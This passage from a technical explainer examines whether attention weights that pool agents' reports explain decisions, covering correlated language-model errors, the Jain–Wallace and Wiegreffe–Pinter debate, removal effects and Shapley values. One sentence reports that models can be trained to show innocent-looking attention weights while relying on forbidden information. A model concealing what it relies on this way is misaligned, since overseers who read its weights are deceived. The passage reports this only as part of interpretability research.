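| B (logger program) | 0.245 | 2 | 0.49 |
| C (clerk) | 0.090 | −3 | −0.27 |

A has two thirds of the weight but supplies less than a quarter of the pooled output of 0.29. C has the smallest weight, but its contribution is about four times as large as A's and in the opposite direction. Contributions can't be read as percentages either, because B's is larger than the whole output.

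Contributions also depend on where zero is set on the value scale. Suppose a designer adds 1 to every value and has the decision network subtract 1 from the pooled output. Every decision stays the same, but the contributions become 0.73, 0.73 and −0.18, so A now appears to matter as much as B. Comparing contributions therefore requires first choosing a meaningful zero, such as the value the layer produces for an empty report.

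### When weights measure reliability

The weights and contributions above belong to one case, and neither shows whether an agent is usually right. Under some conditions, though, the best weights do measure reliability. Suppose the agents all estimate the same quantity, such as the temperature inside a pallet, and the layer uses their estimates unchanged as values. Suppose also that the estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, with variance σ_i² for agent i.

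The pooled estimate then has error variance Σ a_i²σ_i². This is smallest when a_iσ_i² is the same for every agent, because otherwise moving a little weight from one agent to another would reduce it. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/σ_i²:

a_i = (1/σ_i²) / Σ_j (1/σ_j²)

Softmax produces these weights if the score is s_i = −ln σ_i², since exp(−ln σ_i²) = 1/σ_i². For two thermometers whose errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees, the scores are 0 and −1.39 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted average has an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better thermometer alone.

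Even here the weights measure only relative reliability. If both thermometers became ten times less precise, the weights would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

For yes-or-no reports, the counterpart is the log-odds weights of *Beyond Majority Voting*, described earlier. With K possible answers, the weight of an agent that is right with probability x becomes

ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

The rule selects the answer with the largest total weight. The paper proves that no other rule based on the same information is right more often, provided the agents' answers are independent once the correct answer is fixed. The proof shuffles the options so that position doesn't favor any answer. Because the agents' accuracies are often unknown, the paper estimates them from how their answers agree and differ.

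With four strong language models, these weights scored 90.37% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. A majority vote scored 89.32%, and the best single model scored 91.02%. On predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health program, the weights scored 85.78%, the majority vote 85.24% and the best single model 85.32%. These gains over the majority vote are small, though some combinations with weaker models gained much more, up to 14.2 percentage points.

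### Correlated reports

Reliability and the best weight come apart when agents tend to make the same errors. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone. When two unbiased reports have errors with correlation ρ, the best weight on the first is

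w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets 1 − w. Let the thermometers have standard deviations of 1 and 2 as before, but a correlation of 0.8. Then w = (4 − 1.6) / (5 − 3.2) = 1.33, which leaves −0.33 for the second thermometer. The variance of the combined error is

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂ = 1.78 + 0.44 − 1.42 = 0.8

A negative weight makes sense because the thermometers usually err in the same direction, the second by more. If they read 10 and 12 degrees, the gap suggests that both are too high, and the formula gives 9.33. A softmax average can't produce that estimate because it always falls between 10 and 12.

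Without negative weights, the best choice is to put all the weight on the first thermometer, which leaves the variance at 1. A layer that passes on the raw readings will learn to give the second thermometer almost no weight. Someone reading the weights would conclude that the second thermometer was useless, although its readings could have cut the error variance by a fifth. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives it a weight of exactly zero, and it adds nothing to a weighted average. The softmax weight is near zero in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart.

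The layer can avoid this limit if it learns its values, but the weights then become harder to interpret. It could multiply the first reading by 2.67 and the second by −0.67, and give each a weight of 0.5. The pooled output would be the best possible, but the weights would make the two thermometers look equally relevant and equally reliable.

Negative weights are risky when the correlation is uncertain. If the correlation were actually 0.5, weights of 1.33 and −0.33 would give an error variance of 1.33, which is worse than ignoring the second thermometer. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that the optimal weights of Bates and Granger perform poorly in practice. Simple combinations often beat sophisticated ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle and attribute it partly to estimation error. Because softmax can't produce negative weights, it may lead to better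 decisions, even though its weights don't show what a correlated report could add.

### Copies, and language models that fail together

Reports are perfectly correlated when agents copy one another. Suppose three agents pass on the same report, a fourth reports independently, and all four get equal scores. Each weight is 0.25, so the copied report has a total weight of 0.75. If its value is −1 and the independent report's value is 2, the pooled output is −0.25 and the shipment leaves. If the copied report had been included only once, the output would have been 0.5 and the shipment would have stayed.

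Having m copies of a report has the same effect as having one report with its score raised by ln m, which is 1.10 for three copies. The layer scores each report separately, so a report's score doesn't depend on how many others are identical to it. If the same three agents always copy each other, training may lower their scores, but it can't correct for a copy that someone adds later.

The correction also makes individual weights misleading. The three copies would each have a weight of one sixth and the independent report one half, so the two sources would count equally, as they should. But someone who compares agents one by one would rate the copied source at a third of its proper importance.

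Log-odds weights have the same problem. In the earlier example, six copies of the clerk's verdict, at 0.41 each, would outweigh the image model's 2.20.

Language models from different companies make the same errors far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

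Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. In the set of 71, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to this agreement, while one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model added more than 5 points. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Flawed questions may explain part of the link with accuracy, because good models that gave the correct answer when the answer key was wrong would all seem to make the same mistake.

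These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a pair that rarely fails together can still score high. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure better suited to choosing agents for a combined system. Among pairs of answers in which at least one is wrong, it measures how often both models give the same wrong answer. A low figure means that when one model fails, the other usually doesn't repeat its mistake.

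Shared errors can have a large effect on a combined decision. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper takes as a sign that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, since 15 random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time.

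Confidence may not reveal a shared error either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and found that models from both companies gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The overlap was not statistically significant, and the sample was very small. If the overlap holds up, a layer that gives more weight to confident reports would reinforce such errors.

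*Beyond Majority Voting* tested its weights on MMLU questions where at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong option. The weighted answer was correct on 24.79% of these questions, compared with 17.23% for the majority answer, so weighting corrected only a small part of the majority's errors. The paper also extends its theory to questions of varying difficulty, which make agents succeed and fail together. But the extension assumes that agents' answers to any single question are independent, and that no agent is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one. A tempting wrong option breaks the second assumption. Agreement between agents can't show whether this has happened, so a designer needs cases with known answers to count how often the agents make the same mistake.

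## Testing the weights by changing them

When people explain a decision by pointing to the agent with the largest weight, they usually mean that the decision depended on that agent getting most of the attention. If so, different weights should have led to a different decision. To test this, one runs the system on a case, then replaces the weights and recomputes the output, keeping the encoded reports and the decision network fixed.

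The replacement can be a shuffled copy of the learned weights, an equal weight for every agent, or a set chosen to differ as much as possible from the learned one without moving the output. For the pallet of chocolates, where the agents' values are 0.1, 2 and −3, the results include these:

| Weights on A, B and C | How chosen | Pooled output | Probability of "hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | Learned | 0.286 | 57% |
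| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Equal | −0.300 | 43% |
| 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 | Shuffled | 0.605 | 65% |
| 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | Shuffled | −1.497 | 18% |
| 0, 0.657, 0.343 | Searched for | 0.286 | 57% |

Equal weights would release the pallet, as would three of the five possible shuffles, so the decision depends on the weights. But in the last row, the image model's weight drops from two thirds to zero and the output stays the same. Shuffling and searching can therefore give opposite impressions of the same layer.

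### When other weights give the same output

The last row is possible because the three weights only have to add up to 1 and produce 0.286, which leaves one of them free. If A's weight is a, then B's must be 0.657 − 0.62a and C's must be 0.343 − 0.38a. Any a from 0 to 0.90 works.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. With n reports and a pooled output of d numbers, the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing the output, provided this number is positive. Softmax weights are all above zero, so they can always move a little way in such a direction before any of them turns negative.

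Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, a language model in which each attention head produces 64 numbers. They found that for texts of fewer than 64 tokens (words or fragments of words), the weights could not be changed without changing the output. For longer texts, they separated out the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call *effective attention*. It resembled the raw weights less and less as the texts grew. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peaked on a marker that separates sentences, but effective attention did not. Effective attention can be negative, so its values are no longer shares of an average. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights positive and adding up to 1.

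By this count, when a layer pools five agents whose values have 64 components, its weights normally can't change without changing the pooled output. An exception is when two agents send identical reports, because weight can then move between them without any effect. But if the decision is made by multiplying the pooled output by fixed numbers and adding up the results, that step reduces each agent's value to a single number. Then d is 1, and the five weights can change in three independent directions without changing the decision.

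In that case, the top agent's weight could fall to zero without changing the output if the output lies between the lowest and highest of the other agents' numbers, because some mixture of those numbers then reproduces it. For the chocolates, 0.286 lies between −3 and 2, so A could have had zero weight. Suppose instead that B had the weight of 0.665 and A had 0.245. The output would be 1.085, which no mixture of A and C can reach, and B would need a weight of at least 0.52 to produce it. When agents disagree, it is common for other sets of weights to give the same output with zero weight on the top agent. This becomes impossible only when that agent's value is extreme enough.

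### Jain and Wallace's experiments

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute by testing attention over text, with words in place of reports. Seven of its ten datasets test sorting texts into two categories, such as whether a film review is favorable or whether a hospital discharge summary has the code for diabetes. Two others test answering questions about a passage, and the last tests judging whether one sentence follows from another.

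Jain and Wallace's main model processes the text in both directions with a recurrent network (a BiLSTM), so each word's vector also includes information from the words around it. An attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. For contrast, they also trained a model that encodes each word separately, which is closer to an attention layer over separately encoded reports.

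They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, with the weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much it changes when the word is removed. They compared how the measures ranked the words using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.4 means the rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order.

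The average correlation between weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the recurrent encoder, depending on the dataset and class, and from 0.48 to 0.84 when words were encoded separately. The gap was widest in tasks such as telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball, where the averages for the two classes were 0.08 and 0.13 with the recurrent encoder and 0.65 and 0.66 with the separate encoder.

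Part of this contrast is built in, because when each word has its own vector and the weights are fixed, the gradient for a word contains that word's weight as a factor. Leave-one-out has no such factor, but the separate encoder's correlation was higher there too, by about 0.375 on average. This is fairly encouraging for separately encoded reports, though it guarantees nothing about a particular case. In the warehouse, each report has its own vector, yet the agents rank A, B, C by weight and B, C, A by the size of their contributions.

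Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words, and that the arbitrary ranking of these words can lower the correlation. But they argue that the same noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much higher.

Next they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. Many predictions barely changed, even when one word had most of the weight. In one negative film review, the model gave a 1% probability that the review was positive, and the median change was 0.6 percentage points.

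Probability is an insensitive measure of change when predictions are this confident. Raising the input to the logistic function from −4.6 to −3.6 increases the probability only from 1% to 2.7%, while raising it from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 50% to 73%. Some of the stability that Jain and Wallace observed may therefore come from confident predictions rather than irrelevant weights.

Finally, for each text, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while moving the prediction by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two sets put their weight on entirely different words. (For the chocolates, the divergence between the weights that ignore A and the learned ones is 0.32.) The search often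 got close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 1%.

Summaries from patients with diabetes were the clearest exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the search found only alternatives close to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify the disease almost with certainty, so the model has to attend to them. This fits the rule about extreme values, since no mixture of ordinary words can replace one of these words. Summaries from patients without diabetes contain no such words, and very different weights gave the same prediction. Similarly, a warehouse system's weights may be more informative for a pallet held because of one alarming report than for one released because no agent found a problem.

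Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention layers do not provide meaningful explanations and "should not be treated as though they do". They were more cautious about the individual tests, noting that gradients and leave-one-out are not ground truth and that the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the alternative weights.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to the tests with altered weights. Their first objection was that weights depend on the trained component that computes them, and Jain and Wallace had disconnected that component and substituted their own numbers.

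In the warehouse, a query of (−3.52, 0.65, 0, 0) would give the image model a weight of only 0.01 and leave the output almost unchanged. But the query network computes (2, 1, 0, 0) from the delivery record for the chocolates, and the test doesn't show that a trained network would ever compute a different query from that record. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) addresses a similar concern by defining uniqueness to count only alternative weights that the layer's own score computation can produce.

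The second objection is that another explanation does not make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that the search had far too much freedom, because it treated each text separately and had to match only one number. The longer film reviews average 179 words, which by the count above leaves 177 free directions, so finding an alternative is unsurprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, using the recurrent model and six of the two-way classification tasks. The first test replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the model. They compared F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news tasks and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both news tasks,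 on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence therefore came from models in which learned attention weights barely improved performance.

The second test trains the model eight times from different random starting points, to see how much the weights vary when nobody is trying to change them. They varied little for short film reviews but a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes the distant alternatives that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less surprising. An explanation drawn from one model may therefore not hold for its replacement, though the weights could still describe each model accurately, since each may rely on different words.

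For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights from the recurrent model and fixed them in a simpler model that sees each word by itself. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be useless there. The F1 scores also include weights from an adversary, a model trained to attend elsewhere:

| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
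| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights worked better than those the simpler model learned itself, so they carry information about which words are useful for the task. In the terms of the previous section, this is evidence of task relevance, but it doesn't establish dependence, because the recurrent model may have relied on something else.

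The adversary comes from the fourth test, which meets the objection that nobody had trained the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second complete model to match the first one's predictions while moving its weights away. Its loss for each text is

TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(a_a ‖ a_b)

where ŷ stands for the predictions, a for the weights, and the subscripts a and b for the adversary and the original model. TVD measures how far apart the predictions are, KL how far apart the weights are, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. One set of parameters now has to produce different weights for every text, including texts the model has never seen.

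Wiegreffe and Pinter found such models for all four remaining tasks. Each model's weights differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a possible 0.69, with little or no loss in F1. The only drop was on the short reviews, from 0.831 to 0.823. Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the search over single texts had exaggerated how easily the weights can change. But their full results are less reassuring, since one adversary on the long film reviews reached an average difference of 0.615 with an F1 of 0.905, compared with the original model's 0.902. For diabetes, a difference of 0.646 lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, so diabetes remained the exception that Jain and Wallace had noticed.

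The adversary's weights did badly in the simpler model, where they were worse than equal weights for both kinds of film review. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original weights had captured something that the adversary lost. Another explanation is that a recurrent model mixes information between words. Its vector for "was" can contain what the encoder learned from "waste" nearby, so the adversary can attend to "was" without losing that information. This is not possible in a model that encodes each word separately. It would not be possible with separately encoded reports either, so an adversary there would probably have less room to change its weights.

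### What an explanation has to be

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their objections as a blog post, and Jain replied with another. The joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023) summarizes that reply. Jain agreed that the trained component is the right thing to test, but asked why people then print the weights for a few examples. Jain also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, and asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

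The two sides differ over whether an explanation must be exclusive. Jain and Wallace argue that if "waste" and "was" can each take most of the attention and yield the same prediction, nobody can say that the model made the prediction because it attended to "waste". Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that an explanation need not be exclusive if it only has to be plausible. They accept the requirement for faithful explanations, and grant that looking at the weights does not explain a model that can produce very different weights for the same prediction. They still disagree about how to look for those alternative weights, but this is a much narrower disagreement than the two titles suggest.

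Exclusivity still seems too strict, even for faithfulness. Suppose three thermometers read 10, 12 and 11 degrees, and a layer gives them weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The answer is 11, which the layer would also get by putting all the weight on the third thermometer. But it relied on the first two, because if the first had read 14 and the weights had stayed the same, the answer would have been 13. A unique set of weights also doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If two agents have values of 0 and 3 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, no other weights give the output of 0.3, but the first agent contributes zero despite its weight of 0.9.

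Changing the weights only measures how much the output depends on a particular division of attention. Jain and Wallace showed that the output of their recurrent models often depended on it very little, and the results from the trained adversaries mostly confirm this. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights were not arbitrary and that the degree of dependence differs from task to task. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe agree that attention in such models can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions and that no single answer fits every case.

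An outside party may also want the weights to mislead. As Bibal and colleagues recount, Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can train a model to display innocent-looking weights while still relying on information it should not use.

### Weights that act only as a gate

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why the results depend on the task. When a model classifies a single text, each word's score depends only on that word's own vector and on parameters that are the same for every text. Vashishth and colleagues argue that the layer then works like a *gate*, a component that controls how much of each input gets through. When the model compares two texts or translates one, the score also depends on a query from outside, such as the question or the words translated so far.

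They replaced the weights in both kinds of task. In the table, "retrained" means the model also had equal weights during training, and "shuffled" means they changed the weights only after training. The figures for the first four tasks are percentages of correct answers, and the translation figures are BLEU scores.

| Task | Learned weights | Equal, retrained | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 90.7 | 89.9 | 85.6 |
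| News topics | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Questions about a news article | 63.4 | 32.6 | 8.6 |
| Translation of short captions | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.6 |

In a further check, the attention weights were shuffled for 100 film reviews and 100 short invented stories with questions. The model for reviews still got 84% right, while the model for stories got only 24%.

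The design of the models partly explains these large differences. In Vashishth and colleagues' basic model for sentence pairs, the classifier receives only the weighted average of the first sentence. The second sentence affects the prediction only through the weights, so making them equal removes all information about it. The resulting 33.9% is about what guessing among the three possible answers would achieve. This drop proves that the model needs the information in the weights, but not the stronger claim that each weight measures how much its word mattered.

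Vashishth and colleagues also go too far when they conclude from their argument about gates that weights in single-text tasks cannot reflect the reasons for a prediction. A gate that blocks one report and lets another through would be quite informative. Better evidence for their view is that accuracy hardly changes without the learned weights, although this varies, and shuffling the weights lowered accuracy by 7.8 points on Yelp reviews.

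A layer over agents is like the question-answering models if it has a query. In the warehouse, the query comes from the delivery record, and identical reports led to different decisions for chocolates and bricks. A layer without a query scores each report from its own vector alone. It is closer to the film-review models, so its designer should expect the weights to matter less. Even with a query, equal weights will do less damage if the decision network also receives the delivery record directly.

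### Older models and later retests

All these experiments are from 2019, and most used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in language processing. Jain and Wiegreffe point out that their models had one attention layer, one query and one head. A language model with 13 billion parameters produces about 160,000 sets of weights when it reads 100 tokens. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) and other studies, discussed in the next section, have since changed the attention in models that generate text. However, systems that combine agents' reports often still use one small attention layer with one query and one head, so the 2019 results may apply better to that layer than to current language models.

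The main findings on recurrent models have held up reasonably well. Bibal and colleagues report that Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) shuffled the weights in similar models, on tasks that included question answering and pairs of sentences, and again found that the outputs changed little. This agrees with Jain and Wallace but is hard to reconcile with the collapse Vashishth and colleagues observed on the same kinds of task, so the details of the model evidently matter as well as the task.

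The trained adversary has had more limited success. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) repeated the method successfully for classification, but it failed to produce different weights for question answering and sentence pairs. This supports Vashishth and colleagues, although the failure of one training method doesn't show that no model with such weights exists.

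Later work has weakened the correlation test, the one part that both sides accepted in 2019. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared several established explanation methods with each other and with attention, and found only slight agreement between any two. A low correlation between weights and gradients may therefore mean that either measure is flawed, or that neither is. This objection is weaker against the contrast between encoders, because Jain and Wallace used the same measures for both.

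### Running the test on five agents

Suppose a layer with one head combines reports from five agents, and its last step turns the pooled output into a single number, positive for "hold". The first step is to train a second version with equal weights, as recommended earlier, and compare the two. If they decide new cases equally well, there is little point in explaining decisions by the learned weights. Changing the weights of the finished system can't replace this training run. On long film reviews, Vashishth and colleagues' model lost 6.3 points when they made the weights equal only after training, but 0.8 when they trained it with equal weights from the start.

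Training the original design several times from different starting points is also useful. If the top agent for a given pallet changes from run to run, the weights describe one copy of the system at best, and a difference found by a later search should count only if it is larger than the variation between these runs.

With five agents, the test can try all 120 orderings of the weights instead of sampling shuffles. It should record whether the decision flips and how much the input to the logistic function changes. It should also record how far apart the agents' values are. If all five values are the same, no weights can change the result, so its stability isn't evidence about attention. The same is true if the weights were nearly equal before shuffling.

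Here are two invented cases in which agent A has a weight of 0.6 and the other four agents have 0.1 each. Each agent's value is the number the layer would output if that agent had all the weight.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of A, B, C, D and E | 3, 0.5, −0.5, −1, 0.2 | 0.4, 2, −1, 1, −0.5 |
| Output with learned weights | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| Output with equal weights | 0.44 | 0.38 |
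| Average change when another agent gets the 0.6 | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| Decisions that flip, out of four such changes | 2 | 2 |
| Lowest weight on A that allows the same output | 0.49 | 0 |

Moving the largest weight changes the output much more in case 1, a difference that counting flipped decisions would miss. The other agents' highest value is 0.5, so they could not produce an output of 1.72 without A. The decision network could have reached that output only by giving A about half the weight or more. An engineer who wants to know why the system was so confident can reasonably start with A's report.

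In case 2, the output lies between the values of the other agents, so they could have produced it without A. Equal weights also give almost the same result. "Agent A, 60%" would therefore be a poor explanation of this decision. The test doesn't show that A had no influence, since a different report from A could still have changed the output.

When the last step is linear, one line of arithmetic gives the lowest possible weight on A. A deeper decision network requires a numerical search for alternative weights, as Jain and Wallace did, and very lopsided weights may give the network inputs unlike any in its training. If the search finds weights far from the original ones in most cases, training an adversary can show whether one working system could produce such weights across all cases. If the adversary decides as well as the original on new pallets with very different weights, there is good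 reason to stop showing the weights to managers as explanations. If the adversary fails, the weights have passed a demanding test, but the failure may also mean that the training was too short or λ was badly chosen.

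## Testing the weights by removing reports

Changing the weights shows how much a decision depends on the division of attention, but an engineer usually wants to know how much it depends on each report. The direct way to find out is to remove a report and recompute the output. The change in the output is the report's *removal effect*, or leave-one-out effect. Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with this effect and one other measure.

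### Rescaling the other weights or leaving a gap

The weights of an attention layer add up to 1, so anyone who removes a report has to decide what happens to its share. One option is to rescale the other weights by dividing each of them by 1 − a_i. In a layer that scores every report separately, softmax would produce exactly these weights if the report had never arrived. The output without report i is then

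o₋ᵢ = (o − a_i v_i) / (1 − a_i)

and subtracting the original output gives the removal effect:

o₋ᵢ − o = a_i(o − v_i) / (1 − a_i)

Removing a report has no effect on the output when v_i equals o, whatever the report's weight. Suppose the image model's value for the chocolates had been 0.655, the average of the other two reports once their weights are rescaled. The pooled output would also have been 0.655, and removing the image model would have changed nothing, even though it had about two thirds of the weight. The output would still have depended on its report, because raising its value by 1 with the weights held fixed would have raised the output by 0.665.

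The other option is to leave a gap, so that the remaining weights add up to less than 1. The output then changes by −a_i v_i, which is the report's contribution with the sign reversed. For the actual chocolates, with an output of 0.286, the two methods give these effects:

| Agent | Weight | Effect with rescaling | Effect with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (image model) | 0.665 | +0.369 | −0.067 |
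| B (logger program) | 0.245 | −0.555 | −0.489 |
| C (clerk) | 0.090 | +0.325 | +0.270 |

With either method, removing the logger program's report changes the decision from "hold" to "release", so the decision depends on that report. Ranked by the size of their effect, the agents are in the order B, A, C with rescaling and B, C, A with a gap, and neither order matches that of the weights. The direction of A's effect also depends on the method. Rescaling compares A's value of 0.1 with the 0.655 that the other agents would have produced, so by this measure A lowered the output. Leaving a gap compares 0.1 with zero, which means A raised the output slightly.

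*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) rescaled the weights because a gap shrinks the pooled output towards zero in a way that never happens during training. Rescaled effects also depend only on differences between values, so they stay the same if we add 1 to every value and subtract it again later. As shown earlier, this changes the contributions, and so the gap effects, without changing any decision. A gap makes more sense when zero has a clear meaning, such as the value of an empty report.

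### Shapley values for three agents

Removing one report at a time tests only the case where all the others are present. Shapley values also cover the smaller groups. To compute them, one needs the output for every subset of the reports, here with rescaled weights:

| Reports present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A | 0.100 |
| B | 2.000 |
| C | −3.000 |
| A and B | 0.611 |
| A and C | −0.270 |
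| B and C | 0.655 |
| A, B and C | 0.286 |

The three reports can arrive in six orders. In each order, an agent is credited with the change in output when its report arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over the six orders. A arrives first in two orders and adds 0.100 each time. It changes the output by −1.389 when only B has arrived before it, by +2.730 when only C has, and by −0.369 in each of the two orders where it arrives last. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.13. B's is 1.55 and C's is −1.39, and the three values add up to the output of 0.29.

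A's value is small because large effects in opposite directions cancel, but a manager who saw only the 0.13 would not know that. The values also depend on what the output would be with no reports. Zero is a convenient choice, but if the system leaned towards release and gave −0.6, every agent's Shapley value would rise by 0.2.

A report that arrives alone gets a weight of 1, however low its score. This partly explains why the clerk, with 9% of the attention, has a Shapley value almost as large as the logger program's. If the other weights instead stay fixed when a report is removed, each report adds the same amount in every group, so its Shapley value equals its contribution. This shortcut no longer works if a nonlinear network processes the pooled output before the comparison.

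Reports from five agents form only 32 subsets. The encoders need to run just once per report, so only the small layer and the decision network have to be rerun for each subset. With 20 agents there are more than a million subsets, and a designer would have to estimate the values from a sample of them.

### The case for ignoring the weights

If removal effects and Shapley values are this easy to compute, the weights may seem unnecessary as explanations. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) make this argument about models that read text. They observe that most papers on attention as explanation are about finding the inputs that mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user is usually a developer who needs a faithful answer. *Saliency methods* are designed for this. They measure an input's effect on the prediction through the whole computation,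 while an attention weight describes one step of it.

The simplest method sets each input to zero in turn and records the change in the output, which takes n + 1 runs for n inputs. Others use gradients, which usually need one forward and one backward run. Bastings and Filippova distinguish *sensitivity*, the effect of a small change in an input, from *saliency*, the effect of the input as it stands. For the chocolates, the sensitivities to the three values are the weights and the saliencies are the contributions, so the image model ranks first in sensitivity and last in saliency. Bastings and Filippova also ask why researchers who test attention against gradients don't just use the gradients.

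Their argument is persuasive for a small layer over five agents, because removing reports takes only six runs of a small network and shows the effect on the output rather than on an intermediate step. They accept that attention may suit other users and goals, and mention an experiment by Strout and colleagues in which attention trained on human markings helped people finish a task faster than ordinary attention did.

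One problem with removal is that it can be slow when the system that combines the reports is a large language model. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) found that zeroing each token in turn took 45.2 seconds per film review on a model with 8 billion parameters, while reading off the attention took 0.31 seconds. A later section covers ways to learn removal effects for long texts from a limited number of removals.

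Bastings and Filippova concede that a prediction may change because the altered input is unlike anything in training, rather than because the missing part was important. The validity condition of Madsen and colleagues addresses this problem, and a designer can help meet it by leaving out random reports during training.

The third problem is that removing reports one at a time understates the combined effect of copies. In the earlier example with equal weights, three copies of a report with a value of −1 and one independent report with a value of 2 gave an output of −0.25. Removing one copy raises the output only to 0, while removing all three raises it to 2, so the three single effects of 0.25 add up to a third of the joint effect of 2.25. Shapley values handle this better, assigning −0.52 to each copy and 1.31 to the independent report if the output without any reports is 0. Removing whole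 groups is simpler when the engineer already knows which agents share a source.

### Removing items until the decision changes

Removing one report also doesn't change the decision when another report is enough to produce it. This is probably part of why Serrano and Smith found that single removals seldom changed the decisions of text classifiers.

They worked at the same time as Jain and Wallace but tested a more modest claim, that the weights correctly rank the encoded vectors by importance. This claim doesn't require each vector to still represent its original word. They trained 24 models on four datasets, one of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating. Half the models attended to all the words at once. The others attended to words within each sentence and then to whole sentences, and the tests on these models used only the attention to sentences.

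Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random item. The exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But even when the weights differed by 0.4, the effects were often almost equal. In models that used a recurrent encoder and attended to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. These models typically attended to ten or fewer sentences, which is close to the number of agents in many systems.

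Serrano and Smith therefore removed items from the top of the ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few removals. Finding the smallest set whose removal changes the decision would have meant trying every subset, so they instead compared the attention ranking with three others: a random order, an order by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and an order by that gradient times the weight.

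In the chocolates example, removing agents in order of attention weight takes out the image model first, and the pallet still stays. Removing the logger program next leaves only the clerk's −3, so the decision changes and the pallet goes out. In this layer, the gradient of the output with respect to an agent's weight is that agent's value. Ranking by gradient therefore removes the logger program first, and the decision changes after that one removal.

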